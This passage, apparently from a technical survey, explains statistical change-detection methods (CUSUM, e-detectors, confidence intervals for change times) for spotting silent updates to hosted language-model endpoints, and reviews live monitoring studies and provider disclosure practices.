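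Whitening removes the correlation between probes. The monitor estimates the covariance matrix Σ from the baseline and replaces each round's vector X with Σ^(−1/2) X. But 100 probes have 4,950 pairwise correlations, so estimating Σ takes a baseline of many more than 100 rounds. Whitening also mixes the probes' values, which can spread a shift in one probe over several coordinates. If the noise has a single common cause, subtracting each round's average from every probe's value is simpler. That also removes any shift the probes share, so the monitor must run a separate detector on the average.

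Successive rounds are not independent either. One busy hour tends to follow another, which correlates each round with the next or creates a pattern that repeats every 24 rounds. If the correlation is 0.3 between neighbouring rounds and decays geometrically as rounds get further apart, the CUSUM in the table averages only a few hundred rounds between false alarms, even with a perfect baseline.

Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they applied ocd to earthquake recordings. They fitted the model X_t = φX_(t−1) + ε_t to each sensor and monitored the remainders ε_t, which are closer to independent. With φ = 0.3, detecting a small lasting shift takes almost twice as long as with independent rounds, because each round contains less new information. To remove a daily cycle, the monitor can subtract the average for each hour of the day, although a four-week baseline provides only 28 values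 for each average.

The Feynman replies show how far probe values can be from a normal distribution. If a probe records whether the reply contains the rarer "New York City", a reply that does is 11.1 standard deviations above the mean, yet it occurs by chance about once in 125 rounds. Xie and Siegmund's maximum rule has a limit of about 5.1 for 100 probes, so every such reply would trigger a false alarm. If the baseline is long enough, its histogram will show such extremes, or the clusters that different chips produce.

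For counts, the monitor should use exact binomial probabilities. For log probabilities, it can convert each value to its rank in the baseline or cap it at three standard deviations. Capping delays detection of large shifts only a little. With the CUSUM in the table, a shift of 7 would take about three rounds to detect instead of one or two.

### Testing a threshold on the endpoint's own record

Block resampling addresses several of these failures together. The monitor draws whole days at random from the baseline, joins them into long artificial histories and runs the detector on each one. Each day keeps its rounds in order, with all their probes, so the histories preserve the real correlations, daily cycle and extreme values. Each history should begin with its own artificial baseline, drawn in the same way, or the simulation will leave out baseline error. The method cannot reproduce swings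 that last longer than a block or rare faults absent from the baseline.

Another check is to run the detector over recorded quiet rounds, in which nobody suspects a change. If n quiet rounds produce no alarm, the average run length is at least n/3 with 95% confidence. Confirming an average run length of 5,000 rounds therefore takes 15,000 quiet rounds without an alarm, or 20 months of hourly data from one endpoint. A monitor of 189 endpoints would collect that many in 80 hours, but the result would describe the endpoints as a group, and a noisy endpoint could raise false alarms much more often.

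Once the monitor has realistic histories, it can set the threshold as Chen and colleagues do for ocd. They simulate many 5,000-round histories without a change, record the statistic's highest value in each, and set the threshold so that 37% of these values fall below it. This makes the average time to a false alarm about 5,000 rounds, because that time is roughly exponentially distributed and so exceeds its average with probability 1/e, or about 37%. Since ocd has three statistics, they find a threshold for each and then scale all three by a common factor chosen the same way.

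If the time to a false alarm is exponentially distributed with an average of 5,000 rounds, 9.5% of monitors raise one within the first 500 rounds. The threshold's reliability also depends on the quality of the histories used to set it. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, point out that many common methods rely on a high-quality simulator or a large record of past data, and they offer an alternative with an explicit threshold that requires neither.

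### Betting against an unchanged model

An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the model has not changed. It is like the payout from a $1 bet at fair or unfavourable odds. A payout of $20 is evidence of a change, because an unchanged model produces one that large with probability at most 1/20. An e-process is a running series of such payouts whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the observer decides to stop. For an unchanged model, the chance that the series ever reaches 20 is also at most 1/20, so the observer can check it after every round.

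For the question that a model answers "yes" 70% of the time before a change and 50% afterwards, the bettor stakes all the money on a change each round. A "no" multiplies the money by 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and a "yes" multiplies it by 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. If the model is unchanged, the bet is fair, because 0.3 × 1.67 + 0.7 × 0.71 = 1. After the change, the natural log of the money rises by an average of about 0.087 a round, so reaching $20 takes about 34 rounds.

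A single bet works poorly if the change comes late, because by then most of the money has gone. The solution is to open a new $1 bet every round. In this invented run, the change comes after round 5:

| Round | Answer | Bet opened in round 1 | All bets together | Best single bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.51 | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| 3 | No | 0.85 | 3.71 | 1.67 |
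| 4 | Yes | 0.61 | 3.36 | 1.19 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.43 | 3.12 | 0.85 |
| 6 | No | 0.72 | 6.86 | 1.67 |
| 7 | No | 1.21 | 13.10 | 2.78 |
| 8 | Yes | 0.86 | 10.07 | 1.98 |
| 9 | No | 1.43 | 18.45 | 3.31 |
| 10 | No | 2.39 | 32.42 | 5.51 |

The computer can update the total without storing every bet. If L_t is the multiplier for round t, the total is M_t = (M_(t−1) + 1) L_t, which is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. The value of the best single bet follows the same rule with max(M_(t−1), 1) in place of M_(t−1) + 1, and its logarithm is essentially Page's CUSUM.

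Both columns are e-detectors, running scores whose expected value, whenever the observer stops, is at most the expected number of rounds so far. If the alarm comes when the score reaches A, the expected score at the alarm is at least A, so the expected number of rounds before a false alarm is also at least A. A threshold of 5,000 therefore guarantees an average run length of at least 5,000 rounds. The chance of a false alarm within the first m rounds is at most m/A, which at this threshold is about 0.5% for the first day of hourly rounds.

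The guarantee slows detection somewhat. For one normally distributed probe with an assumed shift of 1, the logarithm of the threshold is 8.5, compared with 6.7 for the CUSUM threshold chosen to give the same average run length. The higher threshold adds about four rounds to a delay of 14.

In return, the guarantee holds even if the rounds are not independent, as long as the odds never favour the bettor, whatever the earlier answers were. An error in the baseline rate can break this condition. If the unchanged model answers "no" 35% of the time, the bets above gain 4.8% a round on average and will eventually cause a false alarm. A cautious monitor would set the odds for 35% from the start. The guarantee then holds as long as the chance of a "no" never exceeds 35% before a change, even if it varies with load, but detection takes nearly twice as long.

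The same approach works for values that are far from normally distributed. If X lies between 0 and 1 and its baseline mean is at most μ, the multiplier can be 1 + λ(X − μ), for any λ from 0 to 1/μ that the monitor sets before X arrives. The expected multiplier is then at most 1, whatever the shape of the distribution. Shin and colleagues used such bounds to track a basketball team's winning and losing margins, which are hard to model.

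An average of e-detectors is an e-detector, however strongly they depend on one another. A monitor can therefore run one per probe and average the scores without whitening. With 100 probes, the score of a single shifted probe must reach 500,000 to bring the average to 5,000 on its own. This takes about 26 rounds if the probe shifts by 1 and the bet assumes a shift of that size. Xie and Siegmund's maximum rule took 25.5 rounds in simulations that assumed independent probes.

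When the baseline is unknown, Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, compute the total of the bets for every possible baseline and use the smallest, so the alarm is raised only when the data are inconsistent with an unchanged model at any baseline. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, instead estimate fair odds from a fixed baseline sample. Their proof of false-alarm control holds only as the sample grows without limit, but 30 observations were enough in their tests, which included notes written by a medical AI system. For the "yes" or "no" question, however, 30 answers would leave a standard error of 8 percentage points, which is too large for bets of the size used above.

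### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

Moen limits the chance that CHAD ever raises a false alarm. In betting terms, this means the monitor has $1 to divide among all future bets instead of a new dollar every round. The total is then an e-process, so if the model hasn't changed, the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 5%.

Later bets have to be very small. With the stakes Saha and Ramdas suggest, a bet opened in round 5,000 gets about a millionth of a dollar. To reach $20, it must grow 15-million-fold, whereas an average run length of 5,000 requires only 5,000-fold growth. On a logarithmic scale this is about twice as far, so the delay roughly doubles. Saha and Ramdas also show that if the baseline is unknown, any detector with such a lifetime limit has some chance of never detecting a given change.

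With 189 endpoints, a lifetime false-alarm limit of 5% each allows at most about nine false alarms in total on average, provided that monitoring of an endpoint stops after its first alarm. If monitoring restarts, the new run needs its own limit. A lifetime limit suits a monitor whose alarms lead to public accusations. For routine checks whose alarms are easy to follow up, setting the threshold by average run length is usually better because it detects changes sooner.

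### P-values that share a baseline

Stability Monitor uses e-value methods to combine its p-values, which are not independent because they all come from comparisons with one baseline fingerprint. If the baseline happens to contain unusually many "yes" answers, every later fingerprint will seem to have too few.

Suppose each round gives a standardised difference from the baseline, and the monitor adds up 24 of these as if they were independent, using a limit meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate:

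| Size of baseline, in rounds | Correlation between two differences | Actual false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 7% |

Converting the p-values to e-values does not solve the problem by itself. The quantity 1/(2√P) is an e-value, since it averages 1 when P is evenly spread between 0 and 1. Multiplying such e-values is safe only if each has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones. With a shared baseline, a run of low p-values makes another low one more likely, so the product can grow without any change in the model. Averaging e-values is safe under any dependence, but it allows only one check, after a number of rounds set in advance.

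Leshin and colleagues recorded exactly one change event per intervention in the validation tests, so the dependence caused no visible problems there. But they made each change after only a few fingerprints, which left little time for a false alarm.

A fixed baseline is safest when it is much larger than a single round. Another option is to compare each new value with all the earlier ones. If the rounds are interchangeable, the rank of the newest value among all values so far is independent of the earlier ranks. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) includes conformal test martingales, which bet on ranks like these, among its methods for detecting change. After a change, though, post-change values gradually fill the comparison group, so the evidence weakens if the alarm does not come soon.

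### A false-alarm budget for 189 endpoints

Checking 189 endpoints every hour amounts to 4,536 tests a day. If each endpoint's detector has an average run length of 5,000 rounds, the expected number of false alarms is 4,536/5,000, or about 0.9 a day. Dependence between endpoints makes the alarms cluster but does not change the average. The table shows what stricter budgets cost, using the minimum delay of about 2 ln γ rounds for a change of total size 1:

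| False alarms across all endpoints | Average run length per endpoint | Minimum delay, in rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 a day | 5,000 | 17 |
| 1 a week | 32,000 | 21 |
| 1 a month | 136,000 | 24 |
| 1 a year | 1.7 million | 29 |

Cutting false alarms from 331 a year to one adds only about 70% to the detection delay. Finding the right threshold is harder, because a threshold that gives one false alarm per 1.7 million rounds depends on extreme values that no realistic baseline contains. With an e-detector, the threshold can be set to 1.7 million without estimating those values, as long as the odds are fair.

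Chauvin and colleagues used a much more cautious rule on their 189 endpoints because they could not know when a provider had changed a model. Each hour, they computed S, the average absolute change in the tokens' log probabilities between the latest 24 replies and the 24 before. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over 100 values.

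The false-alarm rate at a threshold of twelve standard deviations depends on the distribution of S. If S were normally distributed, a false alarm would practically never happen. If nothing is known about its distribution, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the chance is at most 1 in 145 per test, which would allow 31 false alarms a day across all the endpoints.

The rule misses small changes because it requires S to exceed 1.0. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities have typically changed by a factor of 2.7. Suppose an update moves each of 20 log probabilities up or down by 0.3, and the serving noise is 0.05. Each average moves by 21 standard errors, but S is only about 0.3, so the rule never reports the change.

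The live rule is even less sensitive to sparse changes. If only one of 20 tokens moves, its log probability has to change by 20 to trigger an alarm, which means its probability changes by a factor of almost 500 million. If the noise were normal and independent, a test of the largest single change, set to allow one false alarm a year across all endpoints, would detect a change of about 0.08 half the time. Real noise would require a higher limit, but even a limit ten times as high would catch many changes that the live rule misses.

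A change that lasts 16 hours fills only two-thirds of the newer window, so it must be at least 1.5 in size to bring S to 1.0. Anyone copying the rule should calculate the running mean and standard deviation from rounds before both windows. Otherwise, as new replies enter the window, the rising values of S inflate the standard deviation used to judge them. By the fourth hour, S could be at most about 11 standard deviations above the running mean, however large the change.

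### When to reset the baseline

After a real change, the monitor needs a new baseline. Stability Monitor uses the fingerprint that triggered the alarm, which lets monitoring resume at once but builds that fingerprint's errors into every later comparison. A fingerprint from a single round also reflects the server load at one moment. The permutation test measures variation within a fingerprint, so it doesn't account for differences between busy and quiet hours. This may be why nearly every fingerprint from one provider triggered another alarm.

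After an alarm, the new baseline should be spread over at least a few days, and preferably a week, to cover the daily and weekly cycles. Sending 100 extra rounds in the first hour would not help much, since they would all share similar conditions. Until the new baseline is ready, the monitor can run with a higher threshold or with a detector like CHAD that allows for a short baseline. It should also keep the old baseline, in case the alarm was false or the provider restores the earlier model.

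Resetting on a schedule is riskier because it can hide slow drift. Suppose a model drifts steadily over a year, for a total change of size 1. With a fixed, accurate baseline and an average run length of 5,000 hourly rounds, the evidence reaches the required level of 8.5 after about 66 days. With monthly resets, the evidence reaches only 0.8 before each reset. With weekly resets, it reaches only 0.01, so the monitor will almost certainly never detect the drift.

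A baseline that never changes will eventually trigger an alarm even if the weights stay the same, because providers gradually replace chips and software, which shifts the probe results. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* cites work on systems of AI agents in which fixed baselines may be inadequate for broadly the same reason. The monitor can keep a recent baseline to detect sudden changes and an archive of older ones to detect drift. If it stores one week of hourly rounds from each month, the difference between two of those weeks has a standard error of 0.11 for each probe. A drift of 1 in a single probe over a year would then be detectable at about nine standard errors, even if the monitor had reset its recent baseline every week.

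## From an alarm to a cause

An alarm means only that recent replies differ from the baseline by more than the threshold. At the rates estimated earlier, 1.2 real changes and 1.8 false alarms per endpoint per year, 60% of alarms would be false even if the detector caught every change. A second test on new replies removes most false alarms. If it confirms 90% of real changes and only 1% of false alarms, 98% of the confirmed alarms are real.

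### Confirming that the endpoint changed

The second test should use only replies collected after the alarm, because the replies that triggered it were selected for being unusual. Suppose the monitor tests each of 100 probes separately and allows a 5% chance of at least one false positive across all of them. Confirming a shift of 1 standard deviation in one probe with 90% probability would require about 23 new rounds, and a shift of 0.25 would require about 360.

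The monitor should start repeating the round immediately, in case the change is temporary, and continue for at least a day to cover busy and quiet hours. Repeats also help show whether a failure was due to chance. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected a silent infrastructure change, but the failure could also have been chance. Running 20 repeats on each day would have helped distinguish the two.

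Control endpoints help to locate the change. The most useful ones serve the same model from other providers, or other models from the same provider:

| Same model at other providers | Other models at the same provider | Likely location of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shift | No shift | This endpoint's weights, settings or system prompt |
| No shift | Shift | Software or hardware that the provider's endpoints share |
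| Shift | No shift | A new version of the model that several providers adopted |
| Shift | Shift | The monitor's own software, or a gateway that forwards its requests |

Leshin and colleagues compare each provider with all the others that serve the same model. They measure the distance between one provider's replies and the pooled replies of the rest, then divide it by the median distance across providers. The resulting ratio exposes a single outlier well but stays nearly the same if every provider changes at once. An update that reaches providers one after another appears as a series of spikes.

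There are few controls to compare a closed model against. Some closed models are also available through a second cloud company, but that company may install updates on a different schedule, so a difference between the two endpoints can be temporary.

### Dating the change and finding the shifted probes

In *Inference in high-dimensional online changepoint detection* (2023), Chen, Wang and Samworth, who invented ocd, add a confidence interval for the time of the change and a list of the coordinates that shifted. Their algorithm, ocd_CI, can run after any detector, but they recommend ocd.

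For a single probe, the interval starts some way before the round in which the CUSUM was last zero, to allow for error, and ends at the alarm. With many probes, the algorithm takes these steps after an alarm in round N:

1. It chooses an anchor, which is the probe and assumed shift whose last zero gives the strongest evidence of a change in the other probes. Let g be the number of rounds since that zero.
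2. For every other probe j, it computes U_j(g), the standardised sum of the last g rounds.
3. It lists probe j as shifted if |U_j(g)| is at least d + b_min √g, where b_min is the smallest shift in the grid and d is a safety margin.
4. For each listed probe, it finds b_j, the largest shift in the grid for which |U_j(g)| is still at least d + b_j √g. This is a deliberately low estimate of the probe's shift.
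5. It computes t_j + 4d²/b_j² for each listed probe, where t_j is the number of rounds since the CUSUM for that probe and shift was last zero. The interval starts that many rounds before the alarm, using the smallest value among the listed probes.

For a 95% interval with 100 probes, the recommended margin is d = 0.5√ln(100/0.05), or 1.38. Suppose the smallest total size worth detecting is 1, g is 40 and a probe has U = 5.7. The largest shift in the grid, 0.36, passes the test in step 4, because 1.38 + 0.36 × √40 is 3.7, which is less than 5.7. The allowance 4d²/b_j² is then 58 rounds. If that probe's CUSUM was last zero 42 rounds before the alarm, the interval starts 100 rounds before the alarm.

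The table gives simulated results for 100 probes. The average run length was 30,000 rounds, so the delays are longer than those given earlier for 5,000.

| Total size | Probes shifted | Mean delay, in rounds | Mean length of interval | Intervals containing the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 13 | 34 | 97.0% |
| 2 | 100 | 28 | 82 | 96.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 44 | 122 | 97.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 57 | 143 | 97.1% |
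| 1 | 100 | 101 | 296 | 96.3% |

At one round an hour, 122 rounds take about five days. That interval could have contained all three changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT in late April 2025, so it would not have shown which one caused the alarm.

Chen and colleagues proved that the interval contains the change with at least the stated probability if the rounds are independent and normally distributed with a known baseline, and if the change is at least as large as the minimum size the operator chose. The probes may be correlated with one another. With ocd′, the variant of ocd used in the proofs, a 95% guarantee also requires the change to come within the first tenth of the average run length, which is about four months if the average run length is 30,000 hourly rounds. If the change came later, too many alarms would be false, and an interval based on a false alarm cannot contain the change.

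The researchers also applied an offline method, which is designed for a complete record, to the data available at the time of the alarm. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the change only 68% to 95% of the time, mainly because so few rounds followed the change. A monitor that stores every round can date the change again after collecting more data. With plenty of data on both sides of the change, the offline method's interval extends about 11/‖θ‖² rounds in each direction. For a total size of 1, several more weeks of data could narrow the interval from 122 rounds to about 22, provided the endpoint does not change again.

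With a suitable margin, the list of shifted probes has at least a 95% probability of containing no unaffected probe, even if the monitor makes the list at the moment of the alarm. A second guarantee, that the list includes every probe with a substantial shift, requires more rounds. In simulations where 5 of 100 probes shifted equally, with a total shift of size 1, the algorithm waited about 350 rounds after the alarm and then found all five in 97.6% of trials. With 50 shifted probes, it waited about 3,500 rounds, or nearly five months at one round an hour. Listing every affected probe is therefore practical when a change affects few probes, but rarely when it is weak and spread across many.

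Chen and colleagues tried the method on weekly deaths in the 50 US states and Washington, D.C., after removing the seasonal pattern. It raised an alarm in the week ending 28 March 2020, dated the change to that week or the one before, and listed New York, New Jersey, Connecticut, Michigan and Louisiana. Someone monitoring a language model hopes for a similar result, a short list of probes with something obvious in common.

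### Sending new prompts of the same kind

If the listed probes share a subject, the operator can test whether answers to other prompts on that subject have shifted too. For example, when the answers to three probes about elections shift, the cause may be a new rule on political questions, or it may be something else the probes share, such as a request for a one-word answer. To tell which, the operator can send election questions in other formats, and questions on other subjects that ask for a one-word answer.

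New prompts have no baseline, and the old version of the endpoint may be gone. An operator can prepare for this by setting aside a reserve in advance, such as 300 prompts in the same categories as the battery, and collecting baseline answers to them. The monitor can refresh those answers occasionally and otherwise not use the reserve. Without a reserve, the operator needs a control endpoint that still serves the old version, or a local copy if the weights are public. The reserve also provides some protection against a provider that recognises the regular probes and answers them with the old model.

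### What the pattern of shifts says about the cause

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, separates two kinds of change behind an unchanged name. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider delivers it differently, for example with new safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the name comes to stand for another model. Some patterns favour one explanation over another, but most have several possible causes:

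| Pattern | Likely cause | Other possible causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled answers shift but log probabilities do not | New temperature or other sampling setting | Software that edits replies before sending them |
| The reported number of input tokens rises for the same probe | Text added to the system prompt | New tokenizer |
| Different tokens appear with the same probabilities | New tokenizer | An error in converting tokens to text |
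| Only probes on one subject shift | A rule or filter for that subject | Targeted training, or a new line in the system prompt |
| Nearly all probes shift slightly | New or compressed weights | New system prompt, serving software or hardware |
| Log probabilities alternate between two sets of values | Requests reach two kinds of server | A gradual rollout of a new version |

A change of temperature is particularly easy to recognize because it multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between any two answers' probabilities by the same factor, T_old/T_new. When the temperature falls from 1 to 0.8, a two-answer probe with a 50% share stays at 50%, while 70% becomes 74% and 90% becomes 94%. If the operator plots the new log ratios against the old, a temperature change puts the points on a straight line through the origin, while new weights would usually scatter them.

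An operator who has candidate explanations can rank them by likelihood. Miao and colleagues add up the log probabilities of the new answers under each candidate model and choose the model with the largest total. This is the earlier formula for diverted requests, applied to the case where every request is diverted. In simulations with 16 models and five probes, the method identified the substitute 63% of the time with one reply per probe and 98% of the time with five.

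The same calculation can compare different settings of one model. In the earlier chi-squared example, 50 new replies contained 25 answers of "7", 15 of "3" and 10 others. The baseline shares of 70%, 20% and 10% give a log-likelihood of −56.1. Suppose adding a certain sentence to the system prompt changes the shares to 50%, 30% and 20%. The log-likelihood is then −51.5, so the replies are about 100 times as likely with the sentence as without it. However, another, untested change might produce the same shares.

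Miao and colleagues conclude that text alone cannot establish whether a difference comes from another model, a search tool or the serving software. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), for example, measured several biases in Claude's answers to moral questions, under an identifier whose weights and configuration Anthropic documents as fixed. One component of the bias later halved while a related one stayed the same, and two questions about veterinary care began to produce refusals. The model's use of reasoning had also changed. In June it reasoned before answering in 59% of repeats, and in the closest configuration the researchers could later recover, it did so every time. The shift therefore need not mean that the weights were new, even though its selectivity might suggest retraining on moral questions.

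### When another model grades the answers

Some monitors have a second language model grade each reply. If the grades fall, either the endpoint or the grader may have changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of successive versions of models used to grade essays. Severity differed between the two versions in all five pairs, and agreement scores clearly changed in four.

*Who Drifted* separates the two causes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of replies that people have already scored. The current grader rescores these replies at regular intervals. Because the replies and the human scores never change, only a change in the grader can shift the gap between its scores and the human ones. One detector monitors this gap, and another monitors the grades of new replies. The rule attributes the drift to the grader if the gap detector raises an alarm first, or if it does so within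 a set number of items (the guard window) after the other detector. Otherwise, the rule attributes the drift to the system that wrote the replies.

When only the monitored system has changed, the chance of wrongly attributing the alarm to the grader is at most the anchor detector's false-alarm limit, which was 10% in the experiments. The opposite error depends on which alarm goes off first, since a harsher grader also lowers the grades of new replies and can set off the main alarm before the anchor detector's. One experiment tested this by giving the grader a stricter prompt. With 200 anchors, one of which was scored after every five items, and a guard window of 50 items, the rule wrongly attributed the alarm to the system in 29 of 120 runs on one dataset and 5 of 120 on another. Widening the window to 300 items cut these counts to 10 and 0.

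The method fails with too few anchors. With 50 anchors, one scored every 20 items, the rule attributed 48 of 60 simulated grader changes to the system. With the same small set, the method detected a real change of grader, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, in only 7% of runs. With the larger set, it detected the change in 100% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other.

A monitor with fixed probes can use its stored baseline replies as anchors, regrading them to check whether the grader has changed. It does not need human scores, because it can subtract the grader's original grade for each reply from the new one. When both the grader and the endpoint have changed, the rule attributes the alarm only to the grader, so the operator should regrade the old and new replies with one grader and test the endpoint again. Running an open-weight grader locally avoids most of this problem.

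### What live monitoring has found

Chauvin and colleagues ran the largest published live test. They collected more than 1.7 million replies from 189 endpoints, one per endpoint per hour, over more than four months in 2025. Using the cautious alarm rule described earlier, they flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints:

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoint-years observed |
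| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The number of separate events may be closer to 35, because two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, but they also made up most of the sample. If the OpenAI, xAI and Azure endpoints all served closed models and the rest served open-weight ones, open-weight endpoints still changed about four times as often, at about 1.1 changes per endpoint-year compared with 0.3. Publishing a model's weights evidently does not stop the companies that host it from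 changing how they serve it. The lack of detected changes on OpenAI's endpoints rules out frequent large changes there, but the alarm rule would have missed many small ones.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used border inputs to monitor 53 cheaper endpoints for 23 days. They ran the test once a day, with up to five prompts per endpoint, and counted a change only if the average distance from the baseline stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition, a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the larger study. The two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, so the higher rate does not mean that changes became more common. The four-day condition excludes short incidents like those involving Grok.

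One of the eight alarms matches an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. The alarm and the entry involve the same model on the same host, so coincidence is unlikely. Two more alarms, for DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may be related to a similar redirect that Together AI made on 23 January, but that link is weaker because the changelog covers a different company's servers.

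Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In November, the same system had raised an alarm for nearly every fingerprint of Kimi K2 at DeepInfra and none at Moonshot, the model's creator. Moonshot's endpoint served as a control, and its stability suggests that the alarms came from DeepInfra's service rather than the model or the prompts.

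DailyBench, an attempt to monitor benchmark scores, tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Other researchers have come across changes while studying something else. Facchini tested how models choose which start-ups to fund, first in September 2025 and again a year later. One model was still available under its original identifier, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Because there were no measurements in between, it is unclear when during that year the change happened.

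*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o as an evaluator. An effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. After checking the procedure and the endpoint's name, the researchers called a silent update the only plausible explanation. But eight exact zeros could also result from a fault that made every answer identical or unreadable, which a control endpoint would have helped to rule out.

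In *LLM Judges as Raters*, test prompts sent at temperature zero revealed within hours that the provider had restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 for accounts like the researchers'. A change in access is much easier to notice than a small shift in the model's answers.

Providers have responded to such findings differently. Parasail gave a specific cause, and Together AI had already published its redirect. Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about suspected changes in June and July 2025. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

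### Confirmed causes and missed changes

Of the 45 alarms in the two studies by Chauvin and colleagues, one has a confirmed cause. Parasail's hardware switch is another confirmed case, but Leshin and colleagues do not report how many alarms Stability Monitor raised. The unconfirmed alarms may still reflect real changes. The rule for the 37 was strict, so many of those shifts were probably real, but no one outside the providers knows what caused them.

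Missed changes are harder to count, because a detection rate requires a list of all changes, including those that raised no alarm. The well-documented incidents do not help, because Grok's altered prompts affected the chatbot on X, OpenAI's flattering update was in ChatGPT, and Anthropic was not among the ten providers in the log-probability study.

Two independent monitors could give a rough estimate of how many changes go undetected. If one flags 20 changes, the other flags 15 and they have 10 in common, the standard capture–recapture formula gives a total of 20 × 15/10, or 30. Together they found 25, so about five went unnoticed. This estimate is probably too low, since both monitors tend to catch the same large changes and miss the same small ones.

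No study has yet reported a detection rate for sparse changes on live endpoints. Log-probability tracking used a single prompt, the border-input study used at most five, and Stability Monitor added up the distances for all its prompts. None reported how many probes an update affected. The two confirmed causes, a replacement model and new hardware, could each affect almost any prompt, so they don't test sensitivity to sparse changes.

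Better disclosure would supply the missing dates. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine model developers and seven hosting companies on what they reveal about changes after release. All nine developers offered dated or versioned names, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they reach is the one described in its safety documents. Six developers had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outside testing.

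The law does not yet ensure that providers disclose updates. Abraham and Bucknall point out that frameworks such as the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when a provider must disclose one. The obligations also mainly concern the model itself, whereas many updates alter system prompts, filters or routing. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes and retirements, in documents they can edit at any time. They did not give the promised notice in either of the two cases that could be checked. Facchini proposes that every reply identify the version that produced it, which would date each change to within one round of probes.

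Monitors can already test themselves on model names that providers openly move from one version to another. DeepSeek's changelog, for example, records that the company kept the name deepseek-chat when it upgraded the model behind it to version 2.5. A monitor could follow such names through many upgrades and measure how often and how soon it raises an alarm. These upgrades replace the whole model, however, so the results would mostly reflect sensitivity to large changes. Abraham and Bucknall also propose requiring providers to disclose changes to certain components of a system. If that covered edits to system prompts and filters, it would produce dated examples of the narrower changes that no live study has been able to test.
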